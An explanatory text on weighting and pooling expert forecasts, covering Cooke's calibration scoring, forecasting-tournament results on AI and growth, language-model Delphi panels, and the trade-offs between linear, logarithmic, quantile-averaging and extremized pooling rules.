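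For each question, the expert gives her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If her probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into these intervals with frequencies *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The *statistical accuracy* score measures how well the results fit. Let *s* be the shares of the *M* true answers that actually fell into each interval. The distance between *s* and *p* is

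I(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ),

which is zero for a perfect match. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent of one another, then 2*M* × I(*s*, *p*) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Her score is the p-value: the probability that an expert with correct probabilities would miss by at least this much through bad luck. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

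Someone could score well by giving enormous ranges every time. The *information* score therefore compares her distribution with an even spread over the whole plausible range, which covers all the experts' answers, and the true one where it is known, with 10% added at each end. If *r*ₖ is the share of that range inside interval *k*, then

information = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ),

averaged over the questions. Her weight is proportional to statistical accuracy × information, or zero if her accuracy is below a cut-off.

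Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions about benchmark scores, which run from 0 to 100. Assume also that each expert's average information score equals her score on the typical question shown.

| Expert | Percentiles on a typical question | True answers in the four intervals | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 56% |
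| B | 40, 50, 60 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.15 | 0.36 | 44% |
| C | 47, 50, 53 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.21 | 0.004 | 0% |

For expert A, the distance is 0.2 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.044. Multiplying by 2*M* = 20 gives 0.89, and a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time. Her information score is 0.1 ln(0.05/0.3) + 0.9 ln(0.45/0.2) = 0.55.

Expert C's information score is four times A's, but six of the ten true answers fell outside her 90% ranges, so the product of her accuracy and information scores is about a hundredth of A's. Cooke intended that experts couldn't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. They can't because information scores within a study usually differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

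A cut-off of 0.05 gives C zero weight. In practice, the analyst chooses the cut-off by trying each panelist's accuracy score in turn. Each time, she scores the weighted panel on the same seed questions as if it were a single "virtual expert", and she keeps the cut-off that gives the virtual expert the highest product. Cooke included a cut-off so that, over a long enough test, experts maximise their expected weight by saying what they believe. Panelists with zero weight still affect the result a little, because their answers help set the plausible range.

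Colson and Cooke report the scores of a panel of nine experts who estimated the damage that invasive species had done in the Great Lakes. Based on thirteen seed questions, two experts received all the weight, 65% and 35%. The expert with the highest information score had the worst statistical accuracy, about two in a billion. The panel as a whole scored 0.044 for statistical accuracy with equal weights and 0.93 with performance weights. Its 90% ranges were on average 34% wider with equal weights.

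These scores look more precise than they are. A's 0.83 is the highest possible score on ten questions, because a perfect score would require half an answer to fall below the 5th percentile. Hanea and Nane construct two experts who give identical 90% ranges and differ only in four of their medians. One scores 0.83 and the other 0.39, yet they consider both well calibrated. By that standard, A and B in the example are about equally well calibrated too. But if their accuracy scores had been equal, B would have received 68% of the weight instead of 44%.

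There is a bigger problem for forecasts of explosive growth. The test hardly touches the tails. Only one true answer in twenty should exceed an expert's 95th percentile, which is half an answer in a ten-question test, and the score ignores how far beyond it the answer lies. Two economists whose 95th percentiles for growth are both 10% could disagree a hundredfold about growth above 30%, and Cooke's method would have no way to tell which of them to trust. (At least it doesn't punish long tails much. A forecast of 15, 17 and 75 gets the same information score as one of 40, 50 and 60, although its range is three times as wide, because it concentrates so much probability between 15 and 17.)

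### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Giving experts equal weight requires no test and offends nobody, but one argument against it is that most experts do badly when tested. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Only 133 of the experts had accuracy scores above 0.05. Most panels included at least one or two of them, though, so testing could usually identify someone who deserved more weight.

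To compare the two kinds of weights fairly, the analyst has to hold back some of the seed questions. With ten questions, she computes weights from eight, scores the weighted panel on the other two, and repeats this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of accuracy and information in 42 of the 49 studies. They also gave better single-number forecasts, since an equally weighted average of the experts' medians was typically about 1.6 times as far from the truth as the median of the performance-weighted distribution.

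Performance weights scored higher on the product only because they gave narrower distributions. Their average statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues think the gain in information more than makes up for this, and that may well be true for someone choosing the size of a gas pipe. But a planner who mainly fears being surprised by an extreme would have reason to prefer the equal-weight distribution, which is wider and slightly better calibrated.

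Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. If they were, shuffling the answers among a panel's members should produce about as much variation as the real panel showed. The team shuffled each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, while chance alone would have produced two or three such studies. So some experts are better than others at stating their uncertainty.

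It is harder to say which experts should get weight. One of the studies asked 20 experts about ice sheets and used 16 seed questions to weight their answers. The team recomputed the weights several times, leaving out a different set of three seed questions each time. Eight experts got some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from none to all of it.

In 2015 the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe criticised performance weights, arguing that seed questions mostly test skill at describing probabilities. They said that someone who knows little about the subject but admits it can outscore an overconfident authority, and that there is no reason to expect the higher scorer to do better on the questions that matter. Cooke replied that the weights are supposed to reward calibration, and that calibration on the seed questions should carry over. Rae and Alexander summarise the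 exchange in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017).

Both have a point. The shuffling test shows that calibration is a lasting trait, at least within one set of questions. But the best-calibrated panelist may not know the most about the subject, and analysts usually invite panelists for their knowledge.

Testing experts is a better way to weight their judgments than relying on their reputations. According to Colson and Cooke, Mark Burgman and colleagues found in 2011 that experts' ratings of one another reflected experience and publications but not performance. Colson and Cooke also report that weighting experts by citations can produce badly calibrated panels. An analyst who can't write good seed questions should weight experts equally rather than by reputation.

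### Does any of this carry over to AI?

Nearly all the evidence for Cooke's method compares experts' performance on some seed questions with their performance on others. Researchers later obtained the true answers to the target questions in only two of the 45 studies up to 2006. The gap between seed and target questions is especially wide in AI, where the seed questions would resolve within a year or so but the target might be economic growth in 2050.

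Rae and Alexander doubt that experts can estimate the risk of rare events at all. People become experts by practising on tasks where they find out how they did, and nobody who estimates the chance of an unprecedented event finds out in time to learn from it. Rae and Alexander report that when experts go beyond the data they know, they are no more accurate than lay people but give narrower ranges. Rae and Alexander make an exception where the causes are well understood. They trust a scientist to predict how a given amount of carbon dioxide will affect the temperature, but not how governments will respond. A forecast of AI-driven growth depends both on things that are fairly well understood, such as how much computing power a given budget buys, and on things that are not, such as how employers, voters and regulators will react.

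One reply is that a panel can be useful even when its members aren't very good. Suppose one forecaster expects 2% growth, another expects 10%, and growth turns out to be 5%. Their errors are 3 and 5 points, but their average forecast, 6%, is off by only 1. Rae and Alexander accept this argument. The argument fails when everyone errs in the same direction. If growth turns out to be 15%, the average forecast is off by 9 points, the same error you would expect from picking one of the two at random.

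The other reply is that planners can't avoid estimating the probability. A finance ministry that leaves explosive growth out of its plans is treating the probability as close to zero without having asked anyone. A panel puts its reasons on record, where others can challenge them. This is a good argument for running panels, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a panel's estimate of 1% and its estimate of 3%.

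The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether short-term accuracy can settle long-term disagreements. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, they read another team's summary of its arguments and made final updates to their forecasts. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations, which gave people a reason to share their best arguments.

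Hardly anyone changed their mind. The median superforecaster finished with a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert with 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that so little change would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing clues impartially. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by the results. The participants most worried about AI fit this explanation, because their long-range forecasts were especially extreme but their short-range ones weren't.

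By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the four AI results that happened. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

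| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results have much the same cause, that language models improved faster than people expected, so they aren't four independent tests of whom to believe about AI. The experts' probabilities were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters'. Multiplying those ratios, which assumes independence, favours the experts by about 65 to 1. If the results count as a single surprise, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1. Cooke's chi-square test also assumes independence, so fifteen benchmark questions used as seeds for an AI panel could in effect amount to only two or three.

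The experts were also further off than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. These were mostly different experts, so the comparison is loose, but people who expect their own field to advance quickly will look like good forecasters if it does. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

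The tournament's main question was whether more accurate forecasters held different views about the long run. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the long-term risks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change. Such a test separates good forecasters from bad ones poorly, so it could have missed a real link. Still, the track records from this tournament don't help anyone pick a side in the dispute about AI.

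Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual participants, a much larger gain than anyone could have had by choosing the better of the two groups. Equal weights are therefore the sensible default for target questions decades away, with performance-weighted results reported alongside to show how much the choice of weights changes the combined forecast. The case for performance weights is stronger when questions resolve within a year or two and the seed questions closely resemble the targets.

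### A better record, and who was answering

Forecasters were much better at predicting AI benchmark results in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people had predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
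| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, and only the one for Cybench was far off. These forecasters had an easier task than the participants in the 2022 tournament because they were looking one year ahead instead of two or three, and some of them answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. They did worse on the questions that weren't about benchmarks. Their largest miss was on revenue, which came to nearly twice the median forecast and is the most relevant of these measures to forecasting growth.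 They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did.

The respondents were also unusual. Most had found the survey through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, which ran it. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. People who expect fast progress are more likely to follow a newsletter about it and to fill in a survey. If progress turns out to be fast, they will look like good forecasters whether or not they have any skill.

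Selection bias affects most panels on AI. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a serious danger. Weighting the forecasts can't fix this, because weights only redistribute influence among the people who took part. The analyst can invite people from a list drawn up beforehand, report how many declined, and ask everyone a few background questions so that readers can see whether forecasts differ between groups.

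Epoch AI made such a comparison and found that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate. Here too, a year of results did little to show whose view of the following decades was right.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can score yet

Nobody can reward a forecaster today for being right about 2050. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) consider this one of the main reasons ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, and suggest also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments.

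The best-known version is reciprocal scoring. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. She earns more the closer she gets, and the organiser can pay her the same week. If she expects the other group to work hard at finding the truth, her best strategy is to do the same. In 2021, Karger and three co-authors tried this on questions that would soon resolve, and the forecasts were about as accurate as those of people paid for accuracy.

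The scheme can hide disagreement about tails. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of growth above 30%, but expects the other group's median forecast to be 2%. If her penalty is the squared difference from that median, she expects a penalty of 0.18² = 0.032 for answering 20% and none for answering 2%. She will write 2%, and the organiser will never learn that she disagreed. The panel then looks far more united than it is, and the lost opinion is the sort that a planner would want to examine.

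It is safer to ask each forecaster for both her own belief and her prediction of the others' median, and to pay only for the second. The Persuasion Tournament collected both and paid bonuses for accurate predictions of other people's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, but this is little evidence of whether they were mistaken about AI.

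### Language models as panelists

Human panels are slow and expensive, so Lorenz and Fritz ran Delphi with language models in every role. Five copies of a model each received a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each panelist gave an estimate with reasons, another copy summarised the answers without names, and the panelists revised their estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested single-round panels on questions with known answers. The panels saw how various AI systems had scored on a cybersecurity benchmark and estimated the score of one that had been left out. Panels run on the two strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about 5 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean score of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and the benchmark, the estimates were little better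 than noise, so the panels had been relying on prior knowledge of the systems and not just on patterns in the numbers.

The team then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated how much AI would help people write malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel by only 5 points. But agreement got worse as the questions moved further from what is known. In a study of sea-level rise, both models' median estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median, and the two models' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. Forecasting growth under transformative AI is more like forecasting sea level in 2300 than like estimating a missing benchmark score.

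The panelists' plausible ranges were also poor, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases on the benchmark questions, and the Delphi process made the panel look even more certain. When Lorenz and Fritz measured this, different personas on the same model started 2.4 points apart on average and ended 0.5 points apart, while the same persona on different models started 4.8 points apart and ended 4.4 apart. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel of five. Running several different models and looking at their first answers is a better way to judge how uncertain such a panel is.

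These panels already look useful for testing questions. In a study of ransomware, both models gave strangely low figures for the size of the ransom. Their written reasoning showed that most of the panelists had multiplied a typical payment by the share of victims who pay, because the question sheet listed both. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, and most of the gap disappeared. An analyst could test a growth questionnaire this way before any economist sees it.

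## Combining many distributions into one

A panel of twenty economists produces twenty distributions, but most readers want one. There are at least half a dozen rules for combining, or pooling, them. The choice of rule hardly matters when forecasters roughly agree, but when their probabilities of explosive growth differ by a factor of forty, it can change the published figure from 5% to 15%.

The formulas below allow for weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1, such as those from Cooke's test. The examples weight everyone equally.

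### Three probabilities for one event

Three people give 1%, 5% and 40% as the chance that growth exceeds 10%.

The *linear pool* is the weighted average of the probabilities,

P = Σ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ,

which comes to 15.3%. If exactly one of the three is right and the analyst has no idea which, this is the correct answer. The linear pool also protects high estimates, because it can never fall below the highest forecast times that person's weight. One person who says 40% guarantees at least 13%, however sceptical the other two are.

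The *geometric mean of odds* converts each probability *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three odds are 1 to 99, 1 to 19 and 2 to 3, or 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.667. The cube root of their product is 0.0708, which converts back to a probability of 6.6%. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. On the logarithmic scale, going from 1% to 0.01% is about as big a step as going from 50% to 1%. The method suits forecasters who each hold some evidence, because evidence multiplies odds.

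The *median* is 5%. *Trimming* drops some of the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. With three forecasts, that leaves only the 5%. With twenty, dropping two at each end gives a value between the average and the median.

Here is what happens if one of the three changes her mind.

| Rule | 1%, 5%, 40% | 0.01%, 5%, 40% | 1%, 5%, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 15.3% | 15.0% | 28.7% |
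| Geometric mean of odds | 6.6% | 1.5% | 11.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the sceptic lowers her forecast from 1% to 1 in 10,000, the linear pool barely changes, but the geometric mean falls by more than three quarters. If she says 0%, the geometric mean is 0% whatever the others think. The analyst therefore has to ask what each forecaster meant by 0%, or replace the zeros with some minimum, and the choice of minimum then largely determines the result.

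### Two distributions for one growth rate

Now suppose two economists give whole distributions for growth. One expects 2% and the other 10%, and both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so each economist considers the other's forecast practically impossible.

For whole distributions, the linear pool averages the probabilities at every growth rate:

F(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ Fᵢ(*x*),

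where Fᵢ(*x*) is forecaster *i*'s probability that growth is at most *x*. The result has two peaks, at 2% and 10%. Since the sceptic has half the weight, the pool's 10th percentile is her own 20th, which is 2 − 0.84, or about 1.2%. By symmetry, the 90th is about 10.8%.

*Quantile averaging* averages the growth rates at every probability instead:

Q(*τ*) = Σ *w*ᵢ Qᵢ(*τ*),

where Qᵢ(*τ*) is forecaster *i*'s value at quantile *τ*. The economists' 10th percentiles are 0.7% and 8.7%, which average to 4.7%, and their 90th percentiles average to 7.3%. The pooled curve has a single peak at 6%, a figure neither economist believes. The linear pool gives growth between 4.7% and 7.3% a probability of about 0.3%, and quantile averaging gives it 80%.

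The *logarithmic pool* multiplies the densities (the heights of the curves), each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1:

f(*x*) ∝ Π fᵢ(*x*)^*w*ᵢ.

For a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of odds. It concentrates probability where the forecasters' distributions overlap. In this example, it produces the same curve as quantile averaging, but the two differ when one forecaster is more confident than the other. If the optimist's standard deviation is 3 points instead of 1, quantile averaging still centres on 6%, while the logarithmic pool centres on 2.8%. The logarithmic pool gives more weight to the narrower curve, so an economist can dominate it just by being overconfident. The chance of growth above 10% is then 25% under the linear pool, 2.3% under quantile averaging, and about 4 in 100 million under the logarithmic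 pool.

The linear pool and quantile averaging always have the same mean, which is 6% here, but their spreads differ. The linear pool's variance is 17, the sum of the economists' own uncertainty (1) and their disagreement (16). *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) shows that the variance under quantile averaging is never more than the average variance within each forecast, and that it doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasts are. If the two economists expected 5% and 7% instead of 2% and 10%, quantile averaging would produce the same curve, so the published forecast doesn't show how much they disagree.

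The average also depends on the unit, even when the economists' beliefs stay the same. Annual growth forecasts of 2% and 10% average to 6%. Expressed as doubling times, the same forecasts are 35 and 7.3 years, which average to 21 years, or growth of 3.3%. Expressed as output after 25 years, they are 1.6 and 10.8 times today's, which average to 6.2 times, or growth of 7.6%. The linear and logarithmic pools give the same answer in every unit, and so does the median if the number of forecasters is odd.

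An analyst can combine whole distributions by taking the median of the forecasters' values at each quantile. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* instead takes the median of their probabilities at each value, which gives the same result under certain conditions. The paper finds that this median is better calibrated than the average if the experts are independent and well calibrated. One forecaster with extreme views can't easily shift the median, but it can be unstable when a panel splits. If eleven people expect 2% and ten expect 10%, the pooled curve centres on 2%, but it jumps to 10% if one person switches from 2% to 10%.

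The trimmed pool dates from 2014, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over fifty years of work on the subject. Dropping the outermost distributions makes the pool narrower. An analyst who thinks the panel is overconfident can instead drop the middle ones to make it wider.

### What happens to a long tail

The economist questioned earlier gave a 0.5% probability to growth above 30%, and a power law with an exponent of 2.06 fitted her answers. Suppose her colleagues' forecasts all follow the normal curve with the same median. That curve puts practically no probability on growth above 30%.

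| Rule | Chance of growth above 30%: she is one of two | She is one of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| Quantile averaging | 0.18% | 0.003% |
| Median at each quantile | 0.18% | practically zero |
| Logarithmic pool | practically zero | practically zero |

If one of twenty equally weighted forecasters gives a distribution with a power-law tail, the linear pool multiplies her tail probability by her weight, 1/20. Far enough out, quantile averaging multiplies it by her weight raised to the power of the tail's exponent, which is about 1/480 in this example. In the logarithmic pool, the thinnest tail dominates, so a single colleague with a normal curve is enough to remove her heavy tail. He may not have thought about the tail at all, because he may have supplied only three percentiles and an analyst may have drawn the normal curve through them.

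A careless answer can distort the linear pool in the other direction. If one of a hundred respondents types 50% when she meant 0.5%, she adds about half a percentage point to the pooled chance of explosive growth, and that error may be most of the total. Someone has to check the outlying answers whichever pooling rule the analyst uses.

### What each rule gives up

People want a pooled forecast to behave like the forecast of one sensible person, and no rule manages this in every respect.

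The logarithmic pool's probabilities can depend on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes, but a sensible person's don't. Suppose two forecasters each put 50% on growth below 3%. For growth between 3% and 10%, one says 49% and the other 10%. For growth above 10%, one says 1% and the other 40%. The linear pool gives the three outcomes 50%, 29.5% and 20.5%, while the logarithmic pool gives them 64%, 28% and 8%. The logarithmic pool puts growth below 3% above the 50% both forecasters gave it because it lowers the probabilities of the outcomes they disagree about, and rescaling the total to 100% then raises the probability of the one they agree on. If the analyst had asked only whether growth would exceed 3%, the logarithmic pool would have given 50%.

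*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) cites a 1980 proof that the linear pool is the only pooling method that both keeps a probability when all forecasters agree on it and bases an event's pooled probability only on the forecasters' probabilities for that event.

Ideally, a pooling method also gives the same answer whether forecasters take new evidence into account before or after their forecasts are combined. Suppose the three people who said 1%, 5% and 40% all agree that a new study's result is ten times as likely in a world headed for growth above 10% as in one that isn't. Each multiplies her odds by ten, and they now say 9%, 34% and 87%, which average to 44%. But an analyst who had already averaged the original forecasts to 15.3% and then multiplied those odds by ten would say 64%. The geometric mean of odds gives 41% in either order. Statisticians call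 this property external Bayesianity, and it is the best-known theoretical argument for logarithmic pooling. *Support for geometric pooling* finds that this kind of pooling remains more compatible with Bayesian updating than linear pooling even when forecasters don't start from a common prior (the probability they would give before seeing any evidence of their own).

The argument is weaker than it looks, because the geometric mean is consistent only if the analyst never learns anything about the forecasters. The study is evidence about them, since the person who said 40% found it much less surprising than the person who said 1%. If the analyst raises each forecaster's weight in proportion to the probability she gave the new evidence, the linear pool comes to 64% in either order. Someone who thinks one of the forecasters has roughly the right model of the economy should adjust the weights this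 way.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear pool with a simpler example. Two experts give probabilities of 10% and 1%, and a layperson doesn't know which to trust. The average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The right choice depends on why the experts differ. If they use rival models and one model is right, 5.5% is correct. If each has seen only part of the evidence, both numbers could be far from the right answer.

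### Why averages come out too cautious

Averaging forecasts can be too cautious because it ignores the extra evidence when independent sources agree. Suppose an event has a 50% prior, and two forecasters each have an independent source that is right 80% of the time. Each forecasts 80% or 20%, and each is perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, their average is 80%, but the event happens 94% of the time, because each source multiplies the even prior odds by 4, which gives odds of 16 to 1.

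Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated. They propose stretching the average with a fitted curve to correct this, but fitting the curve requires a set of past questions with known answers.

*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) cites a proof that a linear pool of two calibrated distributions is too wide. Quantile averaging can also produce a distribution that is too wide. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with three forecasters where the combined forecast has an average squared error of 2.83. Its variance should match that figure, but the linear pool's variance is 4.17 on average and the quantile average's is 3.5. *Forecast combinations* points out that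 a more diverse panel can therefore improve the central estimate while making the linear pool's distribution worse.

All of this assumes that the individual forecasts are calibrated. Most experts give ranges that are far too narrow, and the linear pool's extra width partly corrects for this. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes that averaging the quantiles of overly narrow forecasts can produce a pooled forecast that is also too narrow.

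*Extremizing* is the usual remedy for excess caution on yes-or-no questions. The analyst pools the forecasts and then raises the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%:

pooled odds = (geometric mean of odds)^*a*.

With *a* = 2, the two forecasts of 80% combine to give 94%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) explains the method by attributing differences between forecasts to differences in the information behind them. If both forecasters had read the same source, the right value of *a* would be 1. The analyst can't tell from the forecasts alone whether the forecasters relied on the same information.

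Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a rule that does well without this knowledge. They score each rule by how much it improves on the prior in the worst case, as a share of the improvement possible for someone who has seen all the experts' evidence. With three experts, picking one at random guarantees 33%. Averaging guarantees 52%, and no rule that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more than 56%. If the analyst also knows the prior, she can guarantee 60% by multiplying the average's distance from the prior by a fixed factor. This factor is about 1.4 for three experts and approaches √3 (about 1.73) for large panels.

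Forecasts of economic growth illustrate the problem. Growth has historically averaged 3%, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, which average 1.3%. Moving that average 1.4 times as far from 3% gives about 0.6%. This forecast is lower than the average prediction because the models together provide reasons to expect a bad year.

These guarantees require that each extra expert's evidence is worth less the more evidence the analyst already has. Neyman and Roughgarden give an example where this condition fails. Two experts each see the result of a different coin toss, and the question is whether the results differ. Each expert says 50%. Together they know the answer, but no rule for combining forecasts can recover it from two answers of 50%.

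Extremizing is risky when the event is rare, because the direction of the adjustment depends on the starting point. The geometric mean of 1%, 5% and 40% was 6.6%. Ordinary extremizing by a factor of about 1.4 moves it away from 50%, down to 2.3%. But suppose the three people started from a shared prior of 1%, since growth above 10% would be almost unprecedented. Then 6.6% means they have found evidence *for* explosive growth, and applying the same factor to the log odds moves the forecast away from 1%, up to 14%. Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem is about plain averages, not log odds, and moving the plain average of 15.3% away from 1% by the same factor gives 21%. The same theory and the same three forecasts can therefore yield anything from 2.3% to 21%, depending on the scale the analyst picked and a prior that nobody asked the forecasters about.

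### Tests of quantile averaging

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, tested both rules on growth forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists put probabilities on near-term US growth and inflation. Quantile averaging beat the linear pool whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident.

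Cooke found nearly the opposite. He applied quantile averaging to the 49 expert panels that he and his colleagues had used to compare weights, and tested whether each pooled forecast could plausibly be calibrated. At the 5% level, where a perfectly calibrated rule should fail on two or three panels by chance, the equally weighted linear pool failed on 2 and quantile averaging failed on 28. At the 0.1% level, where failing takes much stronger evidence of miscalibration, the linear pool failed on 1 and quantile averaging on 15. The typical error of quantile averaging's central estimate was also about one and a half times as large as the linear pool's.

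Cooke has a stake in this result because his own method is a linear pool with unequal weights, but that is unlikely to explain a margin of 28 to 2. Quantile averaging made up for most of its poor calibration by giving narrower ranges. On Cooke's combined score, it averaged 0.14 and the linear pool averaged 0.15. Whether the two methods are equally useful to a planner depends on how much the planner minds outcomes falling outside the forecast range.

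On one of the panels, which had nine experts and was about GDP, the linear pool's calibration score was 0.06 and quantile averaging's was 0.0005. On another, about oil, the linear pool scored 0.88 and quantile averaging about 2 in 10 billion. Some of the oil experts' ranges didn't overlap, but that was also true of another panel where quantile averaging did well. Cooke found nothing in the forecasts that would have warned an analyst that quantile averaging would be so poorly calibrated.

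The most likely reason for the conflict is that the two groups of experts differed. Professional forecasters predict growth every quarter and soon see the result, while most of Cooke's experts were badly calibrated. When experts give ranges that are too narrow, averaging the widths produces a range that is also too narrow.

In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng compared quantile averaging with the linear pool on forecasts of weekly Covid deaths, one to four weeks ahead, for the United States, the fifty states and Washington, D.C. Quantile averaging was 4.5% less accurate than the linear pool on average over all 52 series, but 12.5% more accurate on the national series. The better rule also varied within a distribution. For Utah, quantile averaging did better in both tails and the linear pool did better in the middle, while for Arkansas the reverse was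 true. Angular averaging, a compromise between the two rules, beat the linear pool by about 2%. Yu and colleagues' own method, which varies the compromise across the distribution, beat it by 4%. Both methods need past results for tuning.

Cooke does recommend quantile averaging, but only for filling gaps in a single forecast. If an economist has given distributions for growth in 2040 and 2050 and the analyst needs one for 2045, a linear pool could be wider than either, so averaging the quantiles is more sensible.

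### Tests of the geometric mean and extremizing

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested their rule, an extremized geometric mean of odds, on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. It beat several widely used alternatives. *Aggregating forecasts* lists the average and the median among them, and adds that the real forecasts didn't fit the statistical assumptions from which Satopää and colleagues had derived the rule. The best exponent lay somewhere between about 1.2 and 3.9. Exponents in that range would turn the 6.6% from the earlier example into anything from 4.4% to 0.003%.

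The table shows how the rules did on a larger set of 899 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with more weight on recent forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both.

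| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Average of probabilities, extremized | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 0.111 | 0.350 |

The geometric mean clearly beats the plain average, but most of its lead disappears once both are extremized by their best factors (1.55 for the geometric mean and 1.60 for the average). When all the forecasts are on the same side of 50%, the geometric mean is always more extreme than the average, so much of its advantage may come from mild extremizing. Those factors were the best in hindsight, and a factor of 2.5, tried on a slightly smaller set of the questions, gave the geometric mean a worse log score than no extremizing.

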